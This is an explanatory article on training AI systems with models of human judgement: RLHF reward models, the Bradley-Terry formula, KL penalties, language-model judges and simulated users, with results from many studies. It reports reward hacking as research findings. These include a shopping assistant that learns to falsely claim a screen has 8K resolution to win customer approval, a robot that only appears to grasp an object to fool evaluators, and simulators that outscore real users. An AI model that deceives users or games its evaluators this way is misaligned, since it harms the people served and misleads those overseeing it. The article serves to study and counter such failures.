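# Using models of human judgement as the reward for AI systems

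## Why a model of a person stands in for the person

Much of what people want from an AI system, such as a helpful reply or a fair summary, is hard to define with rules, though most readers recognise it when they see it. Developers therefore use human judgements of a system's behaviour to train it. People cannot supply nearly enough of these judgements, so developers also build a model that predicts how a person would judge and use it for most of the scoring. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes as the dominant technique for aligning language models, the systems behind chat assistants, with human goals.

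### The basic loop

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models as shopping assistants in a simulated marketplace. In one example, a customer needs a screen with 8K (very high) resolution, but none of the shop's three screens has it. Only the assistant can see the full table of product features. It can truthfully reply that nothing fits, or it can recommend one of the three and falsely claim that it has 8K resolution.

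The assistant is the *policy*, the AI system that developers train or steer, seen as a rule that maps situations to actions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy more exactly, as a mapping from everything the system has done and observed so far to a probability distribution over its next action. An *action* is whatever the policy proposes. In the shop it is a reply; elsewhere it may be a tool call (a command to other software) or a step in a plan. A *human model* predicts how a person would judge, choose or react, and here it predicts how the customer would rate each reply. When developers use that prediction in training, it becomes the *reward*, a single number for how good the action was. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error so that it produces high-reward actions more often.

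*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model of that name, describes one turn of the training loop in detail. The policy writes eight replies to the same prompt. If the prompt is ordinary chat, a second language model, the judge, reads each reply and returns a score between 0 and 1. The training procedure subtracts the group's average from each score, and the difference determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of that reply. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of language-model judges, gives the example of a group in which six replies score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The average is 0.675, so the differences are +0.125 for each of the six good replies, −0.075 for the 0.6 reply and −0.675 for the zero. When the judge gives all eight replies the same score, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from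 that prompt, which is why Olmo 3's developers discard such groups.

### Why a person cannot do the scoring

Reinforcement learning needs judgements faster than any person can give them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained policies to play Atari video games from human opinions about which of two short clips showed better play. One run took 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at the clips' fifteen steps a second. People spent roughly five hours comparing 5,500 pairs of clips, each clip under two seconds long. Those clips cover at most 275,000 steps, or about half a per cent of the run. A *reward model*, meaning a model of human judgement whose output serves as the reward in training, learned from the comparisons and scored the rest of the run.

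The policies improved on most of the seven games, but on Qbert the policy that learned from real human feedback never got past the first level. Simulated robots did better, and after 700 comparisons they performed nearly as well as robots that learned from the true reward. With 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, the researchers taught one robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function existed. They calculated that labour for 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing about $25, so human feedback still cost more than computing even after the need for it had been cut roughly a thousandfold.

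Training language models has increased the number of judgements needed. The larger of the two reasoning models in *Olmo 3* was trained for 750 steps, each with 128 prompts and eight replies per prompt, for a total of 768,000 replies. Most of these needed no model of human judgement, because a program could compare a mathematical answer with the reference solution or run tests on a piece of code. But about a fifth of the prompts were general chat, and if the batches followed that mix, a language model had to score about 157,000 replies. A step took about 1,000 seconds in a typical run. At that rate, a person doing the scoring would have had to judge a reply every five seconds, day and night, for almost nine days.

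People also can't score the replies ahead of time. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, points out that in the simplest form of this training, the model's replies are used for only one update. The update changes the model, which then has to write new replies that need new scores. Human verdicts on earlier replies can't score the new ones by themselves, but they are useful for training a reward model, which can generalise from them.

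A model removes only part of the bottleneck. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that increasing the replies per prompt from eight to 64 raised the policy's result from 0.17 to 0.65 on one task and from 0.53 to 0.62 on another, but the capacity of the language model judging the replies limited how far the developers could increase their number. People also still have to supply the comparisons for learned reward models and the reference answers for rule-based checks, and *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) counts this reliance on human annotation as an obstacle to scaling both.

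Some actions also need a score before they are carried out, because a low rating comes too late once an assistant has placed an order or deleted a file. Similarly, an assistant that drafts eight replies to a customer cannot show the customer all eight, including the false ones, and ask which to send. A human supervisor could approve each action beforehand, and that may be the right arrangement for rare and weighty actions, but it would defeat most of the purpose of a system that acts many times a minute. A human model can predict a person's rating of each proposed action before the system carries it out.

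### Three forms and two uses

Human models come in three forms, which differ mainly in what they are made from. The oldest in this line of work is the *learned scorer*. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes how one is built. Annotators rank several outputs by some criterion, and developers merge the rankings when more than one person has ranked the same output. The developers then fit a model that can score any output, including ones no annotator has seen, using a formula that turns a difference in score into a probability of being preferred. The scorer reflects the criteria and habits of the particular people who did the ranking.

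A *simulated judge* is a language model that developers instruct or train to judge as a person would. Annotators don't need to rank anything first. *Olmo 3* gives its judge a page of instructions to be impartial and objective, weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and level of detail, explain itself briefly, and then give a score from 1 to 10. The instructions don't specify a person or group whose judgement it should match, so any human standard it applies has to come from its earlier training.

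The remaining form is a *simulation of a particular person*, often called a *digital twin*. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, 2024) describes more than 1,000 of them, each of a real adult in the United States. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for two hours, and a language model used the transcript and survey answers to answer as that participant. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a later discussion of AI copies of personalities, gives the number of people as 1,052 and stresses that the test was narrow. It compared recorded answers on questionnaires and tasks, which does not show that a twin could rate a shopping assistant's replies as the real person would.

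Developers also combine the forms. Liang and colleagues had a large language model play customers and pick the better of two service encounters, and in some experiments they trained a scorer on those picks. That scorer is a model of a model of a person, so any mistake in the simulated customers passes into it.

Any human model can serve as the reward during training or be used to choose among proposals at run time. In training, its score changes the policy. At run time, the policy stays fixed and drafts several candidates, the human model scores them, and the system carries out the one with the highest score. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) studies run-time selection for coding agents, which are language models that work on a software task over many steps. The established methods in its comparison let the agent finish eight attempts at each task and then pick one. Its own method scores unfinished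 attempts and has the agent complete the one selected, which avoids running bad attempts to the end. The score predicts whether the code will solve the task, not whether a person would approve, but a shopping assistant could use a human model to choose among eight draft replies in the same way.

If the human model gives a wrong score at run time, it spoils only one choice, because the system makes a new choice for the next customer. A wrong score in training changes the policy and so affects every later customer, including those in situations the human model never scored.

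The idea of steering a system by predicted judgement goes back to at least 2014, when Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which would take whichever action they expected a person to rate highest. The 2017 work on comparisons made a learned reward practical for complex tasks. A year later Leike and colleagues set out reward modelling as a research programme, in which one model learns what the user wants and a policy learns how to achieve it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) reports that researchers then applied the method to language models, first to text continuation in 2019, with people choosing among four options, then to summaries and later to general chat. From 2022 language models took over part of the judging, beginning with Constitutional AI, in which a language model's feedback supplies the data for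 the reward model.

### Approval and benefit

*Approval* is a person's rating of a proposed action, given before its consequences are known. The shopping assistant example shows how much approval can differ from what is good for the person. A customer who is told that a screen has 8K resolution, and cannot check, will probably be pleased with the service, while one who is told that nothing fits their needs may be a little disappointed but will keep their money.

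Liang and colleagues measured how much a customer benefits with a score they call true utility. The score is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys a product that fails the requirement. If the product meets the requirement, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two assistants. One assistant had learned from ratings that simulated customers gave at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings they gave after they had learned something about how their choice turned out.

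| What the study measured | Learned from ratings on the spot | Learned from ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction on the spot (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about equally right after using them, with slightly higher ratings for the one that served its customers less well. Among people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction at that moment had no significant correlation with true utility.

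The study is small, with ten shopping scenarios and prewritten replies. The researchers gave each participant a requirement, so they could measure benefit easily by checking whether the product had the required feature. Real customers have vaguer needs and sometimes change their minds, so their true utility would be much harder to write down. This makes the gap between approval and benefit harder to see outside the laboratory, but gives no reason to think the gap is smaller there.

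*Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on AI safety, makes a similar distinction in general terms between what people actually want on reflection and the procedures for finding that out, such as asking for their approval or seeing what looks good to them with limited information and time. It places human models entirely among the procedures. In its example, an AI system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and the design looks sensible to the people who check it. If the system learned from human approval, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the system learned to satisfy the same judgement that people use to check the design. The essay argues for more work on systems that do not model people at all, but concedes that this is hard, since it is unclear how to tell a machine which transit network would be useful without drawing on what people want.

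Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. That is plausible for a backflip, which anyone can watch. But the customer in the shop rates a conversation rather than an outcome, and only the assistant can see the table containing the fact that would settle the matter. Lambert and colleagues choose the name "reward model" with this kind of gap in mind, because it describes the model's role as a training target without implying that the model accurately represents human values.

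A human model can mispredict the customer's rating, and more or better data about ratings will help with that. But even a model that predicts the rating perfectly can reward the false claim about the screen, because a customer who believes the claim is satisfied. More ratings of the same kind don't help with this second problem. Training makes it worse, because the policy shifts towards whatever earns a higher score, even past the point where quality falls as the score rises (overoptimisation).

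## Learning a scorer from human comparisons

A learned scorer models human judgement from people's choices, usually between two actions. Developers sample two actions from the policy and ask a person which is better. Once they have enough answers, they fit a scorer to them and train the policy using its scores as the reward. Training changes the policy's behaviour, so the developers collect comparisons of its new actions and fit the scorer again.

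Christiano and colleagues kept updating the scorer while the policy learned from it, using people's comparisons of clips from the policy's recent play. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. People could pick one clip, call the two equally good (half a vote for each) or decline to compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. The researchers chose which pairs to show by fitting several scorers to different samples of the answers and picking the pairs on which the scorers' predictions differed most. This method was crude, and on some tasks it made the results worse.

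Christiano and colleagues found that people are much more consistent when they compare than when they give marks, even though a mark out of ten would seem to yield more information than a choice. On the robot tasks, a scorer that learned to predict comparisons worked much better than one that learned to predict the true reward totals, probably because the totals varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither scorer was consistently better.

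*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual way to build a scorer for text. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a reply into a single number. The scorer takes the prompt and the reply together as input, so the same reply can score well after one question and badly after another. Developers usually train the scorer on each comparison only once, to keep it from memorising them.

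### From choices to scores

Fitting a scorer requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every action has a score, and the probability that a person prefers action A to action B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

The logistic function turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Suppose A is the shopping assistant's false promise of an 8K screen, B is its truthful reply that nothing fits, and the scorer currently gives them 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the probability that a customer prefers the false promise is 1 / (1 + 0.449), or about 0.69.

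The *loss* measures how badly the scorer predicted a choice. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave to the option the person picked:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

If the customer picks A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the customer picks B, which the scorer gave a probability of 0.31, the loss is about 1.17. Training adjusts the scorer to lower the average loss over all the comparisons. Each choice of A increases the difference between the two scores in proportion to 0.31, and each choice of B reduces it in proportion to 0.69, so an unexpected choice has more effect than an expected one. If customers pick A 69 times in 100, the increases and reductions balance when the difference is 0.8, and it settles there.

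The gap between two scores therefore reflects how often people prefer one action to the other, which can be very different from how much better it is. A slight improvement in wording produces a wide gap if everyone notices it. When only one annotator in ten notices a dangerous error, the reply containing it scores higher than the alternative if it is otherwise more attractive.

The formula also follows from a simple account of how people choose. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive it in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* by assuming that a person perceives each action's true score plus a random error and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, the logistic formula gives the exact probability of each choice. Researchers first used models of this family to study how people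 tell sensations apart and how they choose between forms of city transport.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same predicted choices as 1.2 and 0.4, so the scale has no natural zero. The unit is meaningful, because a lead of 1 always corresponds to a 0.73 probability of being preferred. Zeng and colleagues note that the comparisons determine a unique set of scores only once someone fixes the score of a reference action. Because people compare replies to the same prompt, the zero can differ from prompt to prompt. A reply that scores 1.2 is likely to be preferred to one that scores 0.4 for the same prompt, but both may be bad.

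This does no harm in the training loop that Olmo 3's developers use, because subtracting the group's average removes any constant. Christiano and colleagues similarly rescaled their rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread. The constant does matter for a system that has to decide whether any of its drafts is good enough to send, because that decision needs a fixed threshold, which comparisons alone don't supply.

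### From scores to a policy

Developers could simply train the policy to earn the highest possible score. Instead, they usually have it maximise

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. For each reply the policy writes, we divide the probability the policy gives to that reply by the probability the starting model gives to it, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the policy often writes things that the starting model almost never would. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the starting model.

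The KL penalty discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. This helps keep its replies similar to those the scorer learned from, and Leike and colleagues point out that machine-learning models give meaningful predictions only for inputs like those they learned from. Lambert writes that when training goes wrong, a model can produce repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, or mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. He reports that the KL penalty is the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026.

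Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by e^(score/β) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the false promise and the truthful reply, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4 as before. With β at 1, the best policy gives the false promise 69% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.07. With β at 0.1, it gives the false promise 99.97% of the time. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, but no positive value of β makes it more truthful than the starting model, because the false promise has the higher score.

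A real language model has too many possible replies to compute this solution, so developers approximate it with reinforcement learning. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) avoids that stage by using the solution in reverse, to recover differences in score from the policy's probabilities. In the example with β at 1, the policy went from even odds to 69 against 31, and the logarithm of 69/31 is 0.8, which is the difference in score. Developers can therefore replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's probabilities and train the policy directly on the comparisons. However, DPO doesn't produce a separate scorer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) points out that developers can reuse such a scorer to rank or filter replies and can audit it independently of the policy.

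### Robots and video games in 2017

In their robot and Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward from the policy and used it only to measure the result. They also taught behaviours other than the backflip without such a reward. With 800 comparisons a robot learned to move forward on one leg, and with about 1,300 a policy learned to drive level with the other cars in the racing game Enduro, whose own score rewards overtaking them.

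Human comparisons sometimes worked better than the programmed reward. In Enduro, a policy that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it has little to learn from. The human judges favoured any progress towards passing, and the policy that learned from them did better than the same kind of policy trained on the game score. For a simulated robot called Ant, the researchers asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped more than the programmed reward's bonus for staying upright. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, adds that the team spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip and got a less elegant flip than the comparisons had produced.

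The researchers also tried collecting all the human comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, which led to very long rallies. The scorer had presumably learned from the early clips that returning the ball was good, and it received no new comparisons to correct this once the policy could return every ball. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy learns. Yet the standard recipe for language models, as Lambert describes it, is to collect the comparisons first, then fit the scorer and then train the policy. Oprea and Bâra describe newer workflows that refit the scorer repeatedly.

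New comparisons don't help if the person comparing can't see what went wrong. In one task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, and the scorer had predicted their judgement correctly. OpenAI fixed the problem without changing the learning method, by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

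### Trained helpers for the person who judges

A few lines can show whether a hand is holding an object, but they wouldn't help anyone judge machine code, a company's computer network or the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem. For such cases, Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*. Developers first train an agent on a task simple enough for a person to judge unaided. That agent then helps the person judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on.

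Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every comparison would take far too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The person judges the novel from the helpers' reports. Each helper has learned its narrower task from human feedback. In the shop, a helper that read the product table could tell the customer whether the screen has 8K resolution, and the customer would then probably prefer the truthful reply.

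The argument holds only if judging is easier than doing, and Leike and colleagues concede that sometimes it isn't. A person who can't answer a yes-or-no question can't check a bare "yes" either, though they may be able to check an explanation. The helpers must also cover everything the person cares about, because the new agent can do anything with an aspect that no one examines. Leike and colleagues propose having one agent divide up the evaluation and another look for gaps in the division.

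A harder problem is that the helpers also learned from human approval. A helper that has learned to write convincing plot summaries may not write accurate ones, and only someone who knows the book can tell the difference. Leike and colleagues leave open whether such mistakes grow from one level to the next or the process can be made to correct itself. They compare the scheme to a proof by induction, in which each agent is trustworthy because the one before it was, but the comparison holds only if the errors stay bounded.

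### What the formula takes for granted about people

Even with excellent helpers, the scorer must still turn choices into numbers, and the Bradley-Terry formula can do this accurately only if people choose in the way it assumes.

The first requirement is that one score per action is enough. If A leads B by 0.8 and B leads C by 0.8, then A leads C by 1.6, and the formula predicts that people will prefer A to C 83% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists this transitivity among the model's assumptions and adds that people often violate them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that preferences can be circular when different qualities decide different comparisons. A customer might choose one screen over a second for its price, the second over a third for its size, and the third over the first for its brand. Even if the customer makes the same three choices every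 time, the formula fits them best by giving all three screens the same score, so it predicts only a 50% chance of each choice.

The formula also treats every departure from the scores as random error, and it makes errors very rare when the gap is wide. People sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Under the plain formula, a wrong click on a pair with a gap of 10 has a loss of about 10, enough to distort the scores badly. The correction reduces that loss to about 3, but it helps only with random slips. The evaluators who believed that the robot was holding the object all made the same mistake, and more comparisons from them would only have reinforced that mistake in the scorer.

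Finally, the formula treats all annotators as one person with a constant level of carelessness. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares it with variants that multiply the score difference by a reliability number for each annotator. A difference of 0.8 then gives a probability of 0.83 for an annotator with a reliability of 2. For an annotator with a reliability of 0, the probability is always 0.5, so their answers have no effect on the scores. Reliability numbers can distinguish careful annotators from careless ones, but they can't capture differences in what careful annotators want, because all annotators still share one set of scores.

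Lambert and colleagues trace the idea of a fixed reward to control engineering, where the same situation always returns the same value. But people's preferences change with experience, so comparisons collected over several months may not reflect a single set of preferences, even if they all come from the same annotator.

### Learning from reasons as well as choices

A choice also doesn't record why the person made it. Oprea and Bâra note that annotators weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, while the scorer is trained only on which reply won. It may then learn to favour something superficial that tends to go with winning, such as length. They gave ten language models four extra measurements of each reply: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely its meaning matched the prompt. On a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, the models' ability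 to tell chosen from rejected replies rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a scorer that predicts choices better does not always make a better reward, since a policy can lengthen its replies without improving them.

Other researchers ask people for their reasons directly. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road vehicle driving to a goal. Both clips in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles. The person picked the better clip and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". A small neural network then learned to predict both the choice and the ticked reasons. The score and the predicted reasons are computed from a shared internal layer, so learning to predict the reasons also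 changes the features that determine the score.

The researchers also tried a smoothing penalty, which discourages large scores and abrupt changes from one moment to the next and requires no extra work from annotators. They froze each trained scorer and added its score to the ordinary task reward with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. The table shows the share of runs in which the vehicle reached its goal without a collision, and how often three annotators preferred its paths without knowing which policy had produced them.

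| What the scorer was trained with | Success, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and smoothing | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and smoothing | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to choices roughly doubled or tripled how often the annotators preferred the result. But smoothing alone did better than reasons alone on every measure in the table. Adding reasons to smoothing raised the success rate at one weight, lowered it at the other and made little difference to the annotators' preferences, though the combination kept the vehicle furthest from obstacles at both weights. With so few comparisons and only three annotators, it is unclear whether the reasons taught the scorer much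 about people or mostly stabilized a scorer that had too little data.

Training can also use people's reasons in other ways. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes a method in which people compare clips from a learned simulation of the environment and can give several safety justifications for each choice. These justifications become part of the preference label, so the scorer needs no second output. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses people's reasons to train scorers that write out their reasoning before they judge. The researchers turned the written explanations in HelpSteer3, a set of human judgements of chatbot replies, into checklists and rewarded the scorer for covering the same points. The researchers found that the scorer also needs a reward for the right verdict, because otherwise it can reason well and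 then contradict that reasoning in its verdict.

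## Asking a language model to play the human judge

Developers have to fit a learned scorer to human comparisons before using it. They can ask a language model for judgements without this step because it has already learned from a large amount of human writing, including reviews, complaints and arguments about quality. They can also change the standard it applies by rewriting a page of instructions, whereas a learned scorer would need new comparisons.

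### From a prompt to a reward

The prompt for a simulated judge describes the situation and the proposed action, and gives instructions for judging it. In the shop example, it would contain the customer's request for an 8K screen, the assistant's reply, and either a description of the customer or some written principles, such as honesty about the products. The model responds in text, which a program converts into a number.

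The simplest judgement a model can give is a score for a single reply, like the 1 to 10 that Olmo 3's judge gives. Other judges compare replies. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a judge that reads a conversation and two replies, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. The developers run it on every pair of replies to the same prompt and combine the results into rewards. Eight replies make 28 pairs, so this takes many more calls to the judge than scoring each reply once.

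The judge can supply the reward directly during training. Alternatively, it can label pairs of replies in advance, and developers can use its choices as they would use a person's, to fit a scorer or to train the policy by DPO. A fitted scorer usually takes less compute to run than a large language model.

### Written principles and simulated annotators

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, uses a list of principles written by the developers as the standard. The model criticises and revises its own replies using these principles, and the developers train it on the revisions. A model then reads two replies and picks the one that better fits a given principle. In the original work, these choices replaced human comparisons about harmlessness, while people still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness.

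AlpacaFarm, a research framework from 2023, used prompted language models in place of paid annotators so that researchers could try out training methods cheaply before using them with human annotators. For this purpose, the simulated annotators had to reproduce people's inconsistency as well as their average preference, so AlpacaFarm used several models and prompts and flipped some of the answers at random.

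Anthropic still trains its Claude models with written principles. In January 2026 it replaced its list with a long document that also explains the reasons behind the principles. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, which can be used to train future versions. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could come from humans, models or both. Neither source gives the share of preference data that comes from a model.

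### Judges that reason before they score

A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes an analysis of the replies before giving a verdict, whereas a conventional scorer outputs only a number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers built such judges first by writing better prompts, then by training them on example judgements, and more recently by using reinforcement learning, in which the judge receives a reward when its verdict matches a known answer. For human comparisons, that answer is the reply the person chose.

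*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an earlier NVIDIA report, describes this last approach. The developers trained a language model with 235 billion parameters as a judge, using two collections of human preferences and a set of synthetic safety examples. They chose a generative judge because earlier research had found that it handles unfamiliar replies better than a Bradley-Terry scorer, which reduces *reward hacking*, where a policy earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses the same kind of judge. Although the judge supplies the policy's rewards in these systems, much of its own training data still comes from human choices.

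Other developers seem to be adopting similar methods. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model for tasks whose results are hard to verify, and that the developers of GLM-5 wrote criteria such as expressiveness and coherence for chat data. The survey adds that developers often document these practices only partly.

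A judge rewarded only for matching people's choices can pick the right reply for a poor reason. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, set out to train judges that decide by the differences people would care about. Their judge lists the differences between two replies and labels each one material or immaterial. Length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asked for them. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria for that pair, assesses both replies on each criterion, and weighs the results to pick a winner.

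A larger language model wrote the example judgements. When it drafted the criteria it could see the list of differences but not the replies, which made it harder to invent criteria in defence of a favourite. The researchers kept only examples whose verdict matched the preference label in the data. They trained the judge to imitate 50,000 of these and then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 other pairs, chosen because the judge got them right between two and six times out of eight. The reward in this stage is

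(1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (total match with the reference reasons / number of reference reasons)

Another language model matches the judge's stated reasons to the reference reasons and rates each match from 0 to 1. Suppose there are four reference reasons and the judge finds two of them, with matches rated 1 and 0.8. The reward is then 1.8/4, or 0.45, if the verdict is right, and 0 if it is wrong. Each stated reason can match only one reference reason, and the calculation ignores any stated reasons beyond the number of reference reasons, so vague statements and long lists don't increase the reward.

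The table compares this with training for the right verdict alone. RewardBench and RM-Bench are public sets of comparisons with known answers, and RM-Bench is designed to catch judges swayed by style.

| Training of the judge | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy | Right verdict without the reference reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Then rewarded for verdicts | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
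| Then rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Rewarding verdicts alone made the judge slightly better on the first set and worse on the second. It also nearly doubled how often the judge was right without the reference reasons. The full method averaged 81.1% over both sets, higher than every other judge in the comparison, though three conventional scorers and one commercial model, GPT-4o, did better on RewardBench. The commercial models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how the method compares with current ones.

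It is also unclear how closely the judge's reasons match people's. In training, it learned from reasons that a larger language model wrote for verdicts people had reached, and those people may have had other reasons. Another language model wrote the reference reasons for a further test on HelpSteer3, starting from pairs on which the annotators agreed.

Some judgements need more evidence than a text provides. People judge a website by using it, so Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, had an AI agent click and type in web applications and gave the judge a recording. They tested this on 6,858 pairs of applications that real users had voted on. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the votes 65.6% of the time with only the code, 67.6% with a screenshot as well, and 69.1% with the recording. Another, GPT 5.6 Luna, showed no reliable improvement.

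As with learned scorers, a more accurate judge may not make a better reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies using chess-style ratings. A policy that learned from a trained judge peaked at 803 when the judge reasoned first and at 961 when it only answered. The policy that learned from the trained reasoning judge later fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy that had learned for equally long from a reasoning judge without the extra training. In a separate experiment, the judge that did best on a fixed test did not produce the best policy.

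### Users who react over a whole conversation

A judge that scores one reply at a time can miss problems that appear later, such as a customer having to repeat a requirement that the assistant forgot. A *simulated user* plays the person's side of a whole conversation and may also rate the assistant along the way.

Language models asked to simulate different users tend to play the same generic one. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, attribute part of the problem to gaps in the prompt's description of the user, which the model fills with assumptions. Without changing the simulator, they had language models compare each simulated conversation with the real one and revise the description accordingly. A judge's rating of the simulation's faithfulness rose from 3.4 out of 10 to 4.9 after one revision and 6.1 after ten.

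Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained the simulator instead. At a given point in a real conversation, the simulator writes four candidate messages. A large language model compares each candidate with the message the user really wrote, in random order and with the user's earlier messages to hand. It answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 means that the real message looks more likely to be the user's and 7 means that the candidate does. The reward is

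(the score or 5, whichever is lower, − 1) / 6

A score of 4, the middle of the scale, earns 0.5, and any score of 5 or more earns 0.67. The cap is there because simulators in early experiments learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

The researchers then asked 360 people to pick out the real message. For each simulator, they collected 600 answers on chats with AI assistants and another 600 on Reddit discussions. The table shows how often people mistook the simulator's message for the real one. Guessing would give 50%.

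| How the simulator learned | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Imitation, then a reward for matching what the user said | 50% | 52% |
| Imitation, then the Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

On chat, the Turing reward did significantly better than both alternatives, but on Reddit it did no better than rewarding similar content. People found the Reddit messages harder to judge, so results near 50% there may partly reflect guessing.

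A simulator can sound like a person without judging like one. When the simulator had only a short summary of the user's traits and no earlier messages, it was still about as hard to detect, but it reproduced less of what the user had actually said. This kind of simulator also doesn't give ratings, so developers who want to train an assistant with it still need a way to turn its messages into a reward.

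Naous, Boutilier and colleagues also had their simulator rate the assistant's replies in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026). Before each new message, the simulator writes notes on what the user thinks of the assistant's last reply: whether it followed the instructions, a rating from 1 to 5, a reaction (critique, praise or neutral) and a few words of feedback. The assistant never sees these notes. They trained the simulator on about 130,000 real conversations, which didn't include such notes, so another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, inferred them. It labelled 85% of the users' reactions neutral, 14% critique and 1% praise.

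The researchers compared the simulator's ratings with real ones on 909 conversations in which people had worked with an assistant on a document or a maths problem and then rated it. They averaged the simulator's ratings over each conversation and calculated the rank correlation between these averages and the human ratings. The correlation is 1 if both put the conversations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

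| Simulator size (parameters) | Documents: prompted / trained | Maths: prompted / trained | All: prompted / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.07 / 0.27 | 0.38 / 0.44 | 0.24 / 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.16 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.30 / 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.23 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.34 / 0.38 |

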